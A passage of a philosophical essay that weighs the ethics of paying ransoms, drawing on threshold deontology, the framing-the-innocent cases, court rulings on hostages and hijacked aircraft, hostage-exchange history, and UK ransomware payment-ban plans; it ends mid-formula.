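Some deontologists think that certain acts are wrong whatever the consequences. Others accept what Rawling, in *Deontology*, calls *threshold constraints*. Cook explains that this position, also known as moderate or threshold deontology, lets people violate a constraint once the consequences of respecting it would be bad enough. For instance, it would forbid torturing an innocent person to save two others but might allow it to save a city.

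A government could treat complicity in this way, refusing to fund a terrorist group for the sake of one hostage but paying if the group held a hundred schoolchildren. It is hard to see, though, why a hundred children would meet the threshold and ninety-nine would not. The philosophers Larry Alexander and Anthony Ellis have both criticized the position. Its defenders can answer that many real distinctions have blurred edges. For example, some people are bald and others are not, even though no particular hair makes the difference.

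A blurred threshold may be philosophically acceptable, but it still gives kidnappers a reason to take many hostages, as the rule consequentialist's disaster clause does. To reduce that incentive, the government would have to subtract the harm of the kidnappings that payment encourages from the harm of refusing, and pay only if the remainder passed the threshold. It would then need the estimates that a duty was supposed to make unnecessary.

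Thresholds also limit the duties that favour paying. A mother may put her daughter ahead of two strangers, and perhaps ahead of several whom her money might only conceivably harm. But even people who would let the driver take the terrorists to one policeman to save his family would surely not let him take them to a crowded market with a bomb. Likewise, if the captors told the mother that her $1 million would pay for such an attack, she would have to refuse.

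## When deterrence would require harming an innocent person

A charity that refuses to pay the aid worker's ransom leaves her with people who may kill her. Deterrence could also require killing an innocent person directly. Suppose the provincial police can't find her captors, so their chief picks an innocent local driver who has no alibi, forges evidence against him and has him hanged as the kidnapper. Everybody believes the verdict, and other gangs give up kidnapping because they fear being hanged too. Anyone who defends refusing ransoms because it saves more people than it harms has to explain why the same argument doesn't justify the hanging.

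### The sheriff and the mob

The best-known case of this kind comes from the philosopher H. J. McCloskey. In J. J. C. Smart's retelling in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), the sheriff of a small town can prevent riots that will kill hundreds only by framing and executing an innocent man. Utilitarianism seems to require the execution, which most people find appalling.

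A sheriff who frames an innocent man to appease a mob isn't deterring anybody. Byas's *Two-Tiered Mixed Theories of Punishment Are Not Safe from the Angry Mob* quotes Philippa Foot's version of the case, in which rioters demand a culprit and threaten bloody revenge on part of the community if they don't get one. The sheriff gives in to that threat by sacrificing another man's life, so he is more like someone who pays a ransom than someone who refuses.

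The case of the hanged driver matches an example by E. F. Carritt, which Rawls discusses. In it, a very cruel crime has become common and nobody can catch the criminals, so officials hang an innocent man to deter others.

### What an act consequentialist can say

Act consequentialists usually reply that the truth might come out. If it did, people would lose respect for the law, and Smart thinks the results could be far worse than hundreds of deaths. Byas also reports the philosopher Kai Nielsen's point that mobs would learn they could get what they want through threats. This is the familiar argument against paying ransoms, and here it counts against framing an innocent person.

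Suppose the riots would kill 200 people and exposure would eventually cost 1,000 lives. Framing one man saves 199 lives on balance if the secret holds, so it does more harm than good once the chance of exposure passes about 20%. Real officials would find it hard to keep the risk that low, since forged evidence has to get past witnesses, lawyers and colleagues. In the police chief's case, the aid worker's captors also know that he hanged the wrong man, so they have no reason to fear him and may reveal what he did in their next ransom demand.

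McCloskey answered by changing the story so that the sheriff has excellent evidence that nobody will find out. If the chance of exposure is 1%, the expected loss from exposure is ten lives, and by this reasoning the sheriff should go ahead. The reply about exposure therefore works against framing an innocent person in most real cases, but doesn't rule it out in principle. It also makes the driver's protection depend on how badly the police forge documents, but the risk of getting caught doesn't seem to be what makes hanging him wrong.

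Smart accepted that utilitarianism could require framing an innocent person. McCloskey had written that Smart alone among contemporary utilitarians was "happy" to accept this, but Smart protested that he wasn't happy about it and hoped that such a case would never arise outside philosophy. He said that we should probably fear a man who could bring himself to frame the innocent, since the same toughness would make him dangerous when he was tempted to do wrong. A utilitarian might therefore prefer to be too squeamish to do it. But Smart also found the opposite verdict unpalatable, because it would mean letting hundreds of people die painfully.

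That is a fair challenge to anyone who would never frame an innocent person, whatever the consequences. But Smart's theory does not limit the verdict to emergencies on that scale. On the figures used earlier for a single ransom, refusing leads to the loss of 0.56 lives on average. An act consequentialist who would refuse to pay to prevent 0.6 deaths should also hang the driver to prevent 1.1, if nobody found out and nothing else was at stake. Someone who accepts the refusal but rejects the hanging must be relying on something besides the number of lives.

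### Telishment

Rawls thought that Carritt's example seemed plausible only because it left out who makes the decision. If officials may hang innocent people, some institution has to give them that power, and a utilitarian should ask whether the institution would do good in the long run. Rawls imagined such an institution, which he called "telishment". Senior judges, after consulting the chief of police, the minister of justice and a committee of legislators, may arrange the conviction of an innocent man if they think it would benefit society, but only during a wave of crimes like the one he is charged with.

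Nobody could reliably check the officials, because the scheme depends on deceiving the public. Once people knew that it existed, they couldn't tell whether a convict was guilty, and they would wonder whether they might be punished next.

Telishment would also weaken deterrence. Rawls compares punishment to a price system, in which the penalty gives people a reason to avoid crime. Suppose would-be kidnappers believe that 30% of kidnappers go to prison, and that framing innocent men raises the figure they believe to 40%. If the scheme then becomes public, they learn that the true figure is still 30%, and that men like them have, say, a 5% chance of prison even if they stay at home. Kidnapping now adds only 25 percentage points to their risk of prison, compared with 30 before the scheme began, so they have less reason to avoid it.

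A rule consequentialist has an especially direct objection, because the theory tests a rule by what would happen if people generally accepted it, and people can't accept a rule that works only while they don't know about it. In *Framed*, Binder and Smith attribute a related view to Jeremy Bentham, who on their reading wanted a government that could identify the public good, pursue it and be seen to do so. Such a government can't deceive the public, so it can't frame anybody. If Binder and Smith are right, Bentham's principles would also count against Critchley's plan for governments to pay ransoms and deny it.

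A no-concessions policy has no such difficulty, because a government can announce it and it deters best when every hostage-taker has heard of it. This difference between refusing ransoms and telishment doesn't depend on any view about killing and letting die.

One could still propose a narrow exception for emergencies. Buha's *Rule Utilitarian and Deontologist Perspectives on Comparisons of Torture and Killing* sets out the rule utilitarian case against a similar exception for torture. Before torturing a suspect to stop an attack, officials have to be right about seven things, including whether the threat is real, whether the suspect knows anything and whether they can tell a true answer from a false one. If each judgment has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, they will be right about all seven only 48% of the time. The police chief would likewise have to be right that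 the kidnappings will continue, that a hanging will stop them, that nothing gentler would work and that nobody will ever talk.

These replies defeat telishment as Rawls describes it, but not every unjust institution needs secrecy. McCloskey pointed out that an unjust system of punishment might be more useful than a just one. Byas develops the point against theories on which judges should convict only the guilty but legislators should pass whatever laws do the most good. Suppose vigilantes will brutally attack blasphemers unless the state outlaws blasphemy, and the police can't stop them. On these theories, the legislature should fine blasphemers, who have done nothing wrong, to protect them and others from worse harm. Judges would then convict only people who broke the law, but the law itself would be unjust.

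Byas also discusses Saul Smilansky's suggestion that utilitarians might have to lower the standard of evidence in criminal trials. Suppose a lower standard would convict 20 more innocent people a year and prevent 50 murders. The government could announce the change openly and still deter crime, because guilty people would remain much more likely than innocent people to go to prison. A rule consequentialist could object only by disputing the numbers.

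Courts convict some innocent people under any workable standard of evidence, so that alone is not enough reason to reject the lower standard. Most people accept that risk but would not let a court convict someone it knows is innocent. When a government adopts a no-concessions policy, the policy resembles a standard of evidence, because nobody knows yet whom it will harm. By the time officials apply it to the aid worker, they know who she is and that she is innocent. If they may still refuse to pay her ransom, it must be because refusing differs from knowingly convicting an innocent person.

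### Guilt as a condition of punishment

Retributivists hold that punishment must respond to wrongdoing, so nobody may punish an innocent person. *The temptations of scapegoating* (2019) describes a version of this view in which punishment respects the offender as a rational being and an equal, and is even the offender's right. The purpose of punishment is to answer the wrong done to the victim, not to deter future crime. On this view, letting ten guilty people go free is better than letting one innocent person suffer.

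On this reply, hanging the driver is wrong however well the police chief hides what he did. Kant's humanity formula adds that the chief plainly uses the driver, because he needs a body on the gallows that the public will take for a kidnapper's, and the driver couldn't share that purpose without agreeing to his own murder.

The objection to killing the driver needs a moral claim about what the police chief may do to people, not only a definition of punishment as a response to guilt. Byas notes that the philosopher Anthony Quinton thought "punishing the innocent" was ruled out on purely logical grounds. But the chief could agree that he was telishing the driver, not punishing him, and still kill him. *Innocence Lost* argues that the moral difference between harming the guilty and harming the innocent lies in forfeited rights. On that account, a kidnapper loses some of his protection against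 harm by kidnapping, while the driver has kept all of his.

The guilt condition doesn't resolve Smart's complaint that respecting it could result in hundreds of deaths. A deontologist who finds that intolerable will have to allow an exception once the number of deaths passes some threshold. The condition also applies only to punishment. A state can harm innocent people without pretending that they are guilty, and a retributivist needs another principle to determine when this is permissible.

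### The German judgment on hijacked aircraft

In January 2003 a man hijacked a small aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed once the authorities had met his demands. In response to this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law that let its defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked aircraft, but only if the hijackers meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop them. Six people who often flew challenged the law, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* declared it void.

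The court's first ground was that the constitution didn't allow the federal government to use military weapons in this way at home. Lepsius explains in *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft* that the court could have stopped there, but parliament could then have amended the constitution and passed the law again. The second ground was human dignity, which no amendment may affect. Ordinary laws can limit the right to life if they are proportionate, but German law doesn't allow anyone to weigh dignity against other goods.

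The judges held that the state would treat the passengers and crew as "mere objects" of its operation to save others. They rejected the argument that passengers consent to the risk when they board, calling it a preposterous fiction. They also rejected the argument that the passengers were doomed anyway, because a person's life has the same protection however little of it remains, and because officials on the ground could rarely be sure that everyone on board would die.

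The Federal Constitutional Court found, however, that shooting down an aircraft carrying only attackers would not violate their dignity, because it would hold them responsible for what they had chosen to do and they could save themselves at any time by turning away. The court still struck down the whole law on the first ground.

The air force would have killed the passengers to stop an attack already under way, not to discourage later hijackers. If a state may not kill innocent people to stop a crash that is minutes away, it is hard to see how it could hang a driver to prevent kidnappings that may never happen. The driver also has a stronger complaint than the passengers, because the air force doesn't need them aboard and would much prefer an empty aircraft, whereas the police chief's plan can't work without a victim.

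That comparison makes part of the court's reasoning look doubtful. The court said that the passengers would die "as a means to save others", but on the account of using people set out earlier, they are in the way and nobody uses them. The judgment is easier to defend as a limit on whom a state may deliberately kill. Someone in the building below could still ask why the passengers' last few minutes should count for more than the decades that the people there will lose. The court answers that the state may not compare the two at all, which will persuade only those who already think some acts are forbidden whatever harm they would prevent.

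The judgment offers much less support for a hostage who wants her government to pay. The judges objected that the state would directly kill the passengers as well as deny them protection, whereas a government that refuses a ransom only denies protection. The court also said that officials normally have wide discretion over how to protect life, citing its 1977 decision on the kidnapped industrialist Hanns Martin Schleyer. German constitutional law thus bans the state almost absolutely from killing innocent people but leaves it considerable freedom to refuse a hostage-taker's demands.

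### Reprisals against takers' relatives

A state can also try to free hostages or deter hostage-takers by seizing, hurting or killing the hostage-takers' relatives. It then resembles a hostage-taker itself, because it threatens one person to make another obey.

The most famous example of deterrence by harming a kidnapper's relative is probably false. Kidnappers in Beirut seized four Soviet diplomats in September 1985 and killed one of them, but the other three came home within weeks. In January 1986 the Jerusalem Post reported that the KGB had castrated and shot a relative of a fundamentalist leader and threatened to do the same to others. A few days later an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times argued that such brutality saved lives. *Alpha Males in Beirut* (Young, 2024) concludes that the story was largely fabricated. Reporters who knew Lebanon had written at the time that Syria and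 friendly militias secured the release, and Young adds that Moscow also asked Iran to press the kidnappers.

According to a declassified American memo in the Reagan Library, the kidnappers wanted Syrian and pro-Syrian forces to withdraw from the area around Tripoli in northern Lebanon, so Syria was the obvious country to ask. The case is no evidence that mutilating relatives works. The KGB's former station chief in Beirut called the reports about relatives a bluff meant to put pressure on the kidnappers, according to RFE/RL's *Kidnapping Of Soviet Diplomats*. If he is right, a threat may have helped, but the Jerusalem Post's report can't have done so because it appeared after the release.

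Better evidence comes from the Second Chechen War of 1999 to 2009. For *Kin Killing*, Souleimanov, Siroky and Krause interviewed former insurgents and eyewitnesses about the killing of insurgents' relatives. They argue that these killings made fighters surrender, discouraged families from taking revenge and deterred potential recruits. In an article for the Modern War Institute, they say the tactic works best when the state dominates militarily and families are large and close. Pro-Russian Chechen units knew who the insurgents were and could find their families even when they couldn't find the fighters. In the first war, when Russia had neither that knowledge nor military dominance, thousands of Chechens joined the insurgency to avenge their relatives.

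This evidence comes from one war, and interviews can't fully separate the effect of killing relatives from the effect of losing to a much stronger army. Insurgents may also respond differently from kidnappers who want cash. Still, an act consequentialist can't assume that reprisals always fail. The better consequentialist objection is that reprisals depend on conditions that seldom last. Souleimanov and his co-authors expect a substantial backlash once the state's dominance ends. In the aid worker's province, where the police can't find her captors, an attack on their families would be more likely to produce new kidnappers.

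Reprisals also escape much of the case against telishment. They need no secrecy, since the state wants every fighter to know what will happen to his family, and they give him an incentive to stay at home because his family is then safe. A rule consequentialist who opposes reprisals must instead argue that they cause a backlash and that officials are likely to abuse the power. The retributive objection still applies in full, because a woman doesn't forfeit any rights by being a kidnapper's sister.

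Israel's highest court dealt with a milder practice, detaining people as "bargaining chips". Israeli courts had convicted a group of Lebanese men of belonging to hostile organisations and taking part in attacks. After they had served their sentences, Israel kept them to trade for its missing airman Ron Arad (Supreme Court of Israel, 2000). In 1997 the court's president, Aharon Barak, had written that holding them seriously offended human rights but was necessary for security. He reversed himself in *Does v. Ministry of Defense* (2000), which the court decided by six votes to three. According to HaMoked, an Israeli human rights organisation, the court ruled that the law didn't allow the state to detain somebody who was no threat to national security.

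The decision interpreted a statute, so it is a weaker limit than the German one. Arad's mother said the court had "abandoned Ron", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel Court Bars 'Bargaining Chip' Detentions*. The aid worker's mother could say much the same about a government that refuses to pay. But Arad, however much he needed help, had no claim to be exchanged for the liberty of men who had finished their sentences.

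### Whether someone who rejects framing may refuse a ransom

Someone who rejects the hanging because the police chief kills and uses an innocent man can consistently refuse to pay the ransom. The driver asks only that the police leave him alone, whereas the aid worker asks for $1 million that will also strengthen an armed group. One can hold that the driver's claim is close to absolute and that the aid worker's, though serious, can be outweighed by the danger to others. The refusal may still be wrong, because if paying would endanger hardly anyone, nothing outweighs her claim, and the fact that it is wrong to frame the driver is no reason to let her die.

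Both acts would be wrong under a broader principle that no innocent person may ever be harmed in the course of deterring others. The charity would then have to pay, at least when nobody else would suffer as a result. But this principle is too broad, because it would also rule out sending a kidnapper to prison when that harms his children. Few people think the courts should let him go for their sake.

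Someone who thinks a sheriff shouldn't frame an innocent man to stop a riot can still support paying ransoms. The two positions would conflict if the sheriff's mistake were giving in to a mob, because the charity would then be wrong to give in to kidnappers. But suppose the rioters would go home for $1 million. Many people who would never hand over the innocent man would pay that without hesitation, even if they worried about the next riot. In the original case, they object mainly to harming an innocent man rather than to giving in.

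Someone who defends refusal only by the number of lives saved is in a more awkward position. They can point out that framings usually come to light and reprisals usually backfire. But to rule out hanging the driver even when it would work, they have to accept some limit on what may be done to one person for the sake of others, and then check whether their own policy stays within it. Declining to send the charity's money probably does, but blocking a transfer from the aid worker's mother is harder to defend, for the reason Kamm gives.

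## Deciding as a family, a company or a government

If the aid worker's mother, her charity and her government each received the same demand for $1 million, it could be right for one of them to pay and wrong for another. They have different obligations to the aid worker, and kidnappers learn different things from what each one does.

### What each of them owes

A hostage's mother has a stronger duty to her daughter than a company or government does, and less reason to worry about setting a precedent. She will probably never deal with kidnappers again, and she has no ransom policy that they could learn from. Her duty doesn't justify saving her daughter no matter how much that harms other people, but nobody can expect her to see her daughter as one citizen among millions.

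The charity's duty comes from employing the aid worker and sending her to the province, so it begins before the kidnapping. In 2012 gunmen shot Steve Dennis, who worked for the Norwegian Refugee Council, and abducted him from a refugee complex in Kenya. He was free four days later. In 2015 an Oslo court found his employer grossly negligent and ordered it to pay him about 4.4 million kroner. The case concerned security, not ransom, but the same reasoning applies. A charity that ignored warnings helped to put its employee in danger, so it owes her more than a bystander would. But it owes her colleagues the same care, so it must also consider that a ransom could make them more attractive targets.

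A government has to treat its citizens alike. If it pays for a minister's daughter, the next hostage's mother can fairly ask why it won't pay for her child. A government can also give away more than money. When Jenkins and his RAND colleagues studied the American policy in the 1970s, they found good reasons for refusal unrelated to deterrence. Releasing prisoners would subvert the criminal justice system, and political concessions would raise the question of whether elected officials or hostage-takers decide foreign policy. Neither reason applies to a family, which can't release prisoners or change foreign policy.

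Governments are employers too. In the early 1970s many American diplomats felt that if their government posted them to countries where they might well be kidnapped, it should take some responsibility for getting them back. A state that conscripts soldiers has an even stronger responsibility for getting them back, because they never agreed to the risk.

An act consequentialist gives these roles no weight in themselves, but the same ransom can have different effects depending on who pays it. Suppose that each ransom funds 0.185 deaths elsewhere. Suppose also that a payment by the mother leads to 0.3 further kidnappings on average, while one by her government leads to 0.7 because kidnappers expect to deal with it again. By the formula for a single payment, the mother should pay if her ransom funds fewer than about 0.34 deaths, and the government should pay only if its ransom funds fewer than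 about 0.04. The mother should therefore pay, and the government should refuse. The figures are invented, but they show how Jenkins could consistently oppose government ransoms and help private parties pay theirs.

### Whether a state may refuse and let relatives pay

Kidnappers who want cash will take it from anyone, so if families always pay, a government's refusal won't make kidnapping unprofitable, but it can lower the ransom. Suppose a government would pay $10 million and a family can raise $200,000. A kidnapper who spends $100,000 on the operation needs a 1% chance of being paid to break even on the government's ransom and a 50% chance on the family's. A government's refusal has more effect when the captors want prisoners freed, because families can't free them.

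The drawback is that a hostage's chances then depend on her relatives' wealth. A government that answers to all its citizens should find this uncomfortable. But stopping rich families from paying would help poor hostages only if it deterred kidnappers. Otherwise it would leave more people in captivity.

Forbidding relatives to pay can deprive the hostage of a rescue that didn't depend on the government, so on Kamm's account it needs a stronger justification than the government's own refusal to pay. Imprisoning the mother for paying would also harm someone the kidnappers had already made suffer.

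The threat of prosecution endangers the hostage because it may stop her mother from paying. The prosecution itself comes too late to affect the hostage, but it harms her mother. A government could spare families this second harm by threatening to prosecute them and never doing so, but the hostage may still die if her mother believes the threat. If everybody knows the threat is empty, kidnappers know it too and can still expect families to pay.

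The mother would have knowingly broken the law by paying, so punishing her would differ from hanging the innocent driver. But a retributivist still has to ask whether she did anything wrong. If her duty as a parent required her to pay, the state would be punishing her for fulfilling that duty.

The government has a better case when it knows what the money will buy. If the captors are about to buy explosives for an attack on a market, the police may stop the mother's transfer for the same reason they may stop anyone else's. This justifies blocking particular payments to particular groups, but not a ban that also covers gangs who would spend the money on cars. It also gives little reason to imprison the mother once the police have stopped the transfer.

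### Peter Lorenz and Hanns Martin Schleyer

Within three years, West Germany gave in to one group of kidnappers and refused another. On 27 February 1975, three days before an election in West Berlin, a left-wing militant group called the 2 June Movement seized Peter Lorenz, the Christian Democrats' candidate for mayor. It demanded the release of six prisoners, one of whom declined to go. The authorities flew the other five to South Yemen, accompanied by a former mayor, and the kidnappers then let Lorenz go unharmed.

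Seven weeks later, six members of another left-wing group, the Red Army Faction, occupied the West German embassy in Stockholm and demanded the release of 26 prisoners. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt refused. The attackers killed two diplomats before their own explosives went off and ended the siege. Some of the prisoners freed in exchange for Lorenz returned to violence. Gabriele Kröcher-Tiedemann shot and badly wounded Swiss border guards in 1977, and Rolf Heissler later received a life sentence for murdering two Dutch customs officers.

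On 5 September 1977 the Red Army Faction ambushed Hanns Martin Schleyer, the president of the employers' association, in Cologne. They killed his driver and three police officers and demanded the release of eleven prisoners. The government stalled while the police searched for him. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt and his wife had stated on record that nobody should exchange prisoners for either of them if they were kidnapped. On 13 October four Palestinian hijackers seized a Lufthansa airliner with 86 passengers and five crew, repeated the demand and also asked for $15 million. Schleyer's son prepared to deliver the money in Frankfurt, but the handover fell through when the press heard about it.

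The son also asked the Federal Constitutional Court to order the federal government and four state governments to release the prisoners and let them leave the country. The judges heard the case behind closed doors on 15 October and rejected the application the next day.

In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 16 October 1977* (1977), the judges agreed that the state must protect every human life, including against unlawful attacks by other people, and must take this duty particularly seriously. But they held that the government normally decides how to do so, and loses that choice only when just one measure could protect life effectively. They didn't think this was such a case, though they said Schleyer understandably saw it differently.

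The judges reasoned that the state owes protection to all citizens as a group as well as to each individual, so it must be free to respond to the circumstances of each kidnapping. They added that if the constitution dictated the response, terrorists could predict it, and the state would be unable to protect its citizens. For the same reasons, the constitutional right to equality didn't require the government to treat all abductions alike, so the exchange for Lorenz didn't entitle Schleyer to one.

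Schleyer's lawyers had also asked the court, as a fallback, to forbid the government from refusing the exchange. That wording treats a failure to protect him as an act against him. The judges didn't discuss this request separately, and they had little reason to, because what the government owed Schleyer can't depend on how his lawyers phrased it.

The argument about predictability is a good reason for courts not to order concessions, but it doesn't show that keeping kidnappers guessing deters them better than a firm policy of refusal. If the constitution had required the government to release prisoners, every militant group would have known in advance that kidnapping works. But governments with no-concessions policies also try to be predictable, so that militants know kidnapping won't work. Discretion does let a government make an exception in an unusual case, but it also lets kidnappers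 hope that theirs will be the exception.

Just after midnight on 18 October, West German commandos stormed the airliner in Mogadishu, Somalia, and freed the remaining hostages. The hijackers had already murdered the captain, Jürgen Schumann. A few hours later, guards at Stammheim prison found two of the group's leaders, Andreas Baader and Gudrun Ensslin, dead in their cells and a third, Jan-Carl Raspe, dying. Official investigations concluded that all three had killed themselves. Schleyer's kidnappers shot him after the prison deaths, and on 19 October police found his body in the boot of a car in Mulhouse, France.

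The two cases don't establish that giving in led to more hostage-taking and refusing ended it, though the order of events fits that reading. The embassy attack followed the Lorenz exchange within weeks, but the Red Army Faction's best-known leaders were in prison throughout, so it had a motive to take hostages whatever happened to Lorenz. After 1977 the group mostly turned to assassinations, which it continued until the early 1990s. By the end of that October, however, those leaders were dead and the rescue at Mogadishu had humiliated the group, so nobody can separate the effect of Schmidt's refusal from the effect of the rescue. If the raid had failed and the passengers had died, most people would remember Schmidt's decision very differently, even though he would have made it on the same evidence.

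### Israel's exchanges of prisoners

Israel has made far larger concessions than West Germany did. Palestinian militants captured the soldier Gilad Shalit near the Gaza border in June 2006, and in October 2011 Israel exchanged 1,027 prisoners for him. He was a conscript, which strengthened his claim on the state, and many Israelis believe a country that sends its children to war must be willing to bring them home.

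One of the prisoners freed in the Shalit exchange was Yahya Sinwar, who was serving four life sentences. He became the leader of Hamas in Gaza in 2017 and helped to plan the attack of 7 October 2023, in which Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Israel paid no ransom money in the exchange, and the greatest later harm came from a man it released. A released prisoner may bring a group experience, authority and a grievance that it couldn't get by hiring someone with ransom money.

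Hamas might have carried out a similar attack under another leader. But if releasing Sinwar raised the chance of such an attack by even one in a thousand, the expected loss was 1.2 lives, more than the one life the exchange could have saved. Officials in 2011 couldn't know what he would do, but they knew they were freeing hundreds of people convicted of deadly attacks, and they could have asked how many deaths to expect from the whole group.

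The table uses the earlier estimate that a deal saves 0.56 lives per living hostage. Its last column gives the number of later deaths per released prisoner at which the exchange would do as much harm as good. The table leaves out foreign hostages and the bodies that Hamas returned.

| Exchange | Living Israeli hostages freed | Prisoners released | Prisoners per hostage | Break-even rate of later deaths |
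|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2011 | 1 | 1,027 | 1,027 | 1 for every 1,800 prisoners |
| November 2023 | About 80 | 240 | 3 | 1 for every 5 |
| January–February 2025 | 25 | About 1,900 | About 75 | 1 for every 135 |
| October 2025 | 20 | About 1,970 | About 100 | 1 for every 180 |

By this measure, the exchange of November 2023 was much easier to defend than the one for Shalit. The prisoners were women and teenagers, so each probably also posed less danger. The two exchanges of 2025 look riskier, but both came with ceasefires, which spared lives on both sides while they held. About 1,700 of the prisoners Israel released in October 2025 were Gazans it had detained during the war, mostly without trial. Israel already had a duty to release any it was holding unlawfully.

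The table also leaves out how exchanges encourage further hostage-taking. Hamas took hostages on 7 October partly to exchange them for prisoners, and the Shalit deal had shown how many prisoners Israel would release for one soldier. In January 2012 a committee under Meir Shamgar, a former president of the Supreme Court, gave the government secret guidelines that reportedly recommended releasing far fewer prisoners in such exchanges. The guidelines never became binding. The next hostages were 251 people whom the state had failed to protect, many of them in their own homes, so its duty to get them back was about as strong as such a duty can be. Keeping to a limit on prisoner releases would have been very hard.

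### What the law now allows

On 27 January 2014 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2133. It calls on states both to prevent terrorists from benefiting, directly or indirectly, from ransoms or political concessions and "to secure the safe release of hostages". It also asks them to encourage companies to follow guidelines for handling kidnappings without paying ransom. The United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Resolution 2133 (2014)* (2014) reports Argentina's view that the resolution had symbolic value but created no legal obligations, and that action against ransom money shouldn't prevent families from getting hostages back.

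Argentina was largely right about the new text, but states already had obligations. Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted after the attacks of September 2001, requires every state to prohibit people in its territory from making money available to those who commit terrorist acts. Later resolutions confirmed that the sanctions on al-Qaeda cover ransoms. These rules do not apply to ransoms paid to a gang with no terrorist connection.

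Some governments haven't acted as they voted. Davis and Wilner (2022), in *Paying terrorist ransoms*, reviewed 20 countries and found that what governments say about ransoms often differs from what happens in private. In their three case studies, they also found no consistent relationship between ransoms and later attacks. Three cases are too few to show that ransoms are harmless, but they are another reason not to assume that each payment funds a fixed number of deaths.

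The United States changed its policy in June 2015, after Islamic State murdered several Americans. James Foley's mother said officials had repeatedly warned her family that they could be prosecuted for paying a ransom. President Obama reaffirmed that the government would not make concessions to terrorist groups. The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- Hostage Recovery Activities* (2015) rules out ransoms, prisoner releases and policy changes, but allows officials to talk to hostage-takers and to help private parties do so.

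The more important change for families was an assurance from the Justice Department. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), the department did not intend to add to families' pain by suggesting that they could face criminal charges. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Hostage Policy* (2015) reports that the department also confirmed it had never prosecuted a hostage's family or friends for paying a ransom. This is close to what Jenkins recommends. He notes that the American policy was never meant to stop private parties from paying.

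The assurance doesn't grant immunity, because giving money to a designated terrorist organisation is still a federal crime and a later administration could enforce the law differently. The White House addressed it to families, not employers, so an American charity has less protection than the aid worker's mother.

Later American measures have mainly concerned citizens whom foreign governments detain. Congress wrote the post of hostage envoy and the interagency recovery team into law in 2020, and an executive order of September 2025 created a blacklist of states that wrongfully detain Americans. Neither measure lifted the ban on concessions to groups, but the United States has repeatedly exchanged prisoners with states, including Russia and Iran. US officials can argue that another government is easier to hold to a bargain and can arrest an American at any time. But that government can also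 learn from an exchange that arresting Americans brings concessions.

British law is stricter towards families. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, anyone who provides money knowing or having reasonable cause to suspect that it may be used for terrorism commits a crime with a maximum sentence of 14 years. The Act makes no exception for relatives. A person can avoid the offence by disclosing the payment and getting official consent beforehand, but a government that refuses to pay ransoms itself seems unlikely to consent.

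In 2015 Parliament also made it a crime for an insurer to reimburse a ransom that it has reasonable cause to suspect went to terrorists. This makes it harder for an employer to pay, but it also excludes insurers, who have an interest in keeping ransoms low. Paying a ransom to ordinary criminals is legal. In 2011 the Court of Appeal ruled that paying a ransom for a ship seized by Somali pirates was neither illegal nor contrary to public policy.

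The aid worker's charity may therefore be allowed to pay one group but commit a serious crime by paying another, even though it can't tell which of them has her. If the charity is British, not knowing protects it from guilt only if it has no good reason to suspect a terrorist link. This gives it a bad incentive to avoid finding out who will get the money.

### The British plan to ban ransomware payments

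The British government already refuses to pay kidnappers, and it now plans to stop other organisations from paying computer criminals. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, a press release of 3 December 2026, announces a ban on ransomware payments by public bodies, including hospitals, schools and councils, and by operators of critical national infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs. The ban isn't law yet. Ministers plan to include it in the National Security Bill and to publish further measures this month.

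Other organisations may still pay. Medium and large ones will have to report a ransomware attack within 72 hours of discovering it and file a second report after 28 days, according to *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026). They must disclose any payment, but only after making it. In 2025 the government proposed that victims outside the ban notify officials before paying, so that officials could block payments that would break sanctions or terrorism finance law. The plans it has now announced don't include this check, although paying a sanctioned group remains illegal. Smaller firms can report voluntarily, as more than 300 businesses did in the past year.

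*UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (Zorz, 2026) cites the BBC as reporting that the ban will also apply when criminals only steal data and threaten to release it, and that organisations that break it could face fines.

The government has announced no exception for danger to life, though it considered one. In the consultation on the plan, 43% of respondents wanted exceptions and 40% didn't, according to the Home Office's *Ransomware legislative proposals* (2025). Supporters mainly cited critical services, national security and threats to life. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said he was looking carefully at exemptions on national security grounds. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Ransomware Payment Ban to Come with Exemptions, Security Minster Say* quotes him as not wanting people to face an "invidious choice between a hospital shutting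 down or going to jail". Two weeks later the Home Office minister, Hanson, told Parliament that the government had made no final decision, so an exception could still appear in the bill (*Cybercrime*, 2025).

Supporters of the ban expect it to change what criminals believe when they decide whether to invest time in an attack. The Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* presents the ban as a chance to do this, but it also notes that organised groups now supply malware to other criminals for a share of the ransom. Attackers therefore need little skill or money, so even a very small chance of payment makes an attack worthwhile.

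The ban will also hardly change the odds for an attacker who doesn't choose his victims. Zorz describes a workshop where some participants thought that most attackers are opportunists and that British victims are probably under 10% of the world total. If, for example, 2% of victims worldwide fall under the ban and 40% of all victims now pay, complete obedience would lower an indiscriminate attacker's chance of payment from 40% to 39.2%. The fall could be even smaller, because some organisations under the ban already refuse to pay. According to Narayan (2026), in *Cybercrime and Cybersecurity*, 52% of British businesses have a rule or policy against paying.

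An attacker who chooses his victims can recognize a hospital, but he may not know that a particular company counts as critical infrastructure, because the government will tell each operator privately and doesn't intend to publish a full list. Martin asked how the ban would deter criminals who can't tell whether a victim is allowed to pay, and a government spokesperson didn't respond. There is a security reason for keeping the list secret, but a commitment not to pay does little to deter criminals who don't know about it.

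### Judging a locked hospital

In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs laboratory tests for the National Health Service. The attack delayed more than 11,000 appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience* (2025). Suppose an attack locks the records and laboratories of a whole hospital, and the criminals demand $1 million for the decryption key.

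An act consequentialist has to ask how much the key would help. Suppose that the disruption will kill two patients on average if the hospital rebuilds its systems from backups, and that paying saves 0.6 of a life once we allow for keys that don't work. Even a hospital that pays then loses 1.4 patients on average. If each payment leads to *r* further attacks on hospitals, and those hospitals pay too, paying is better when

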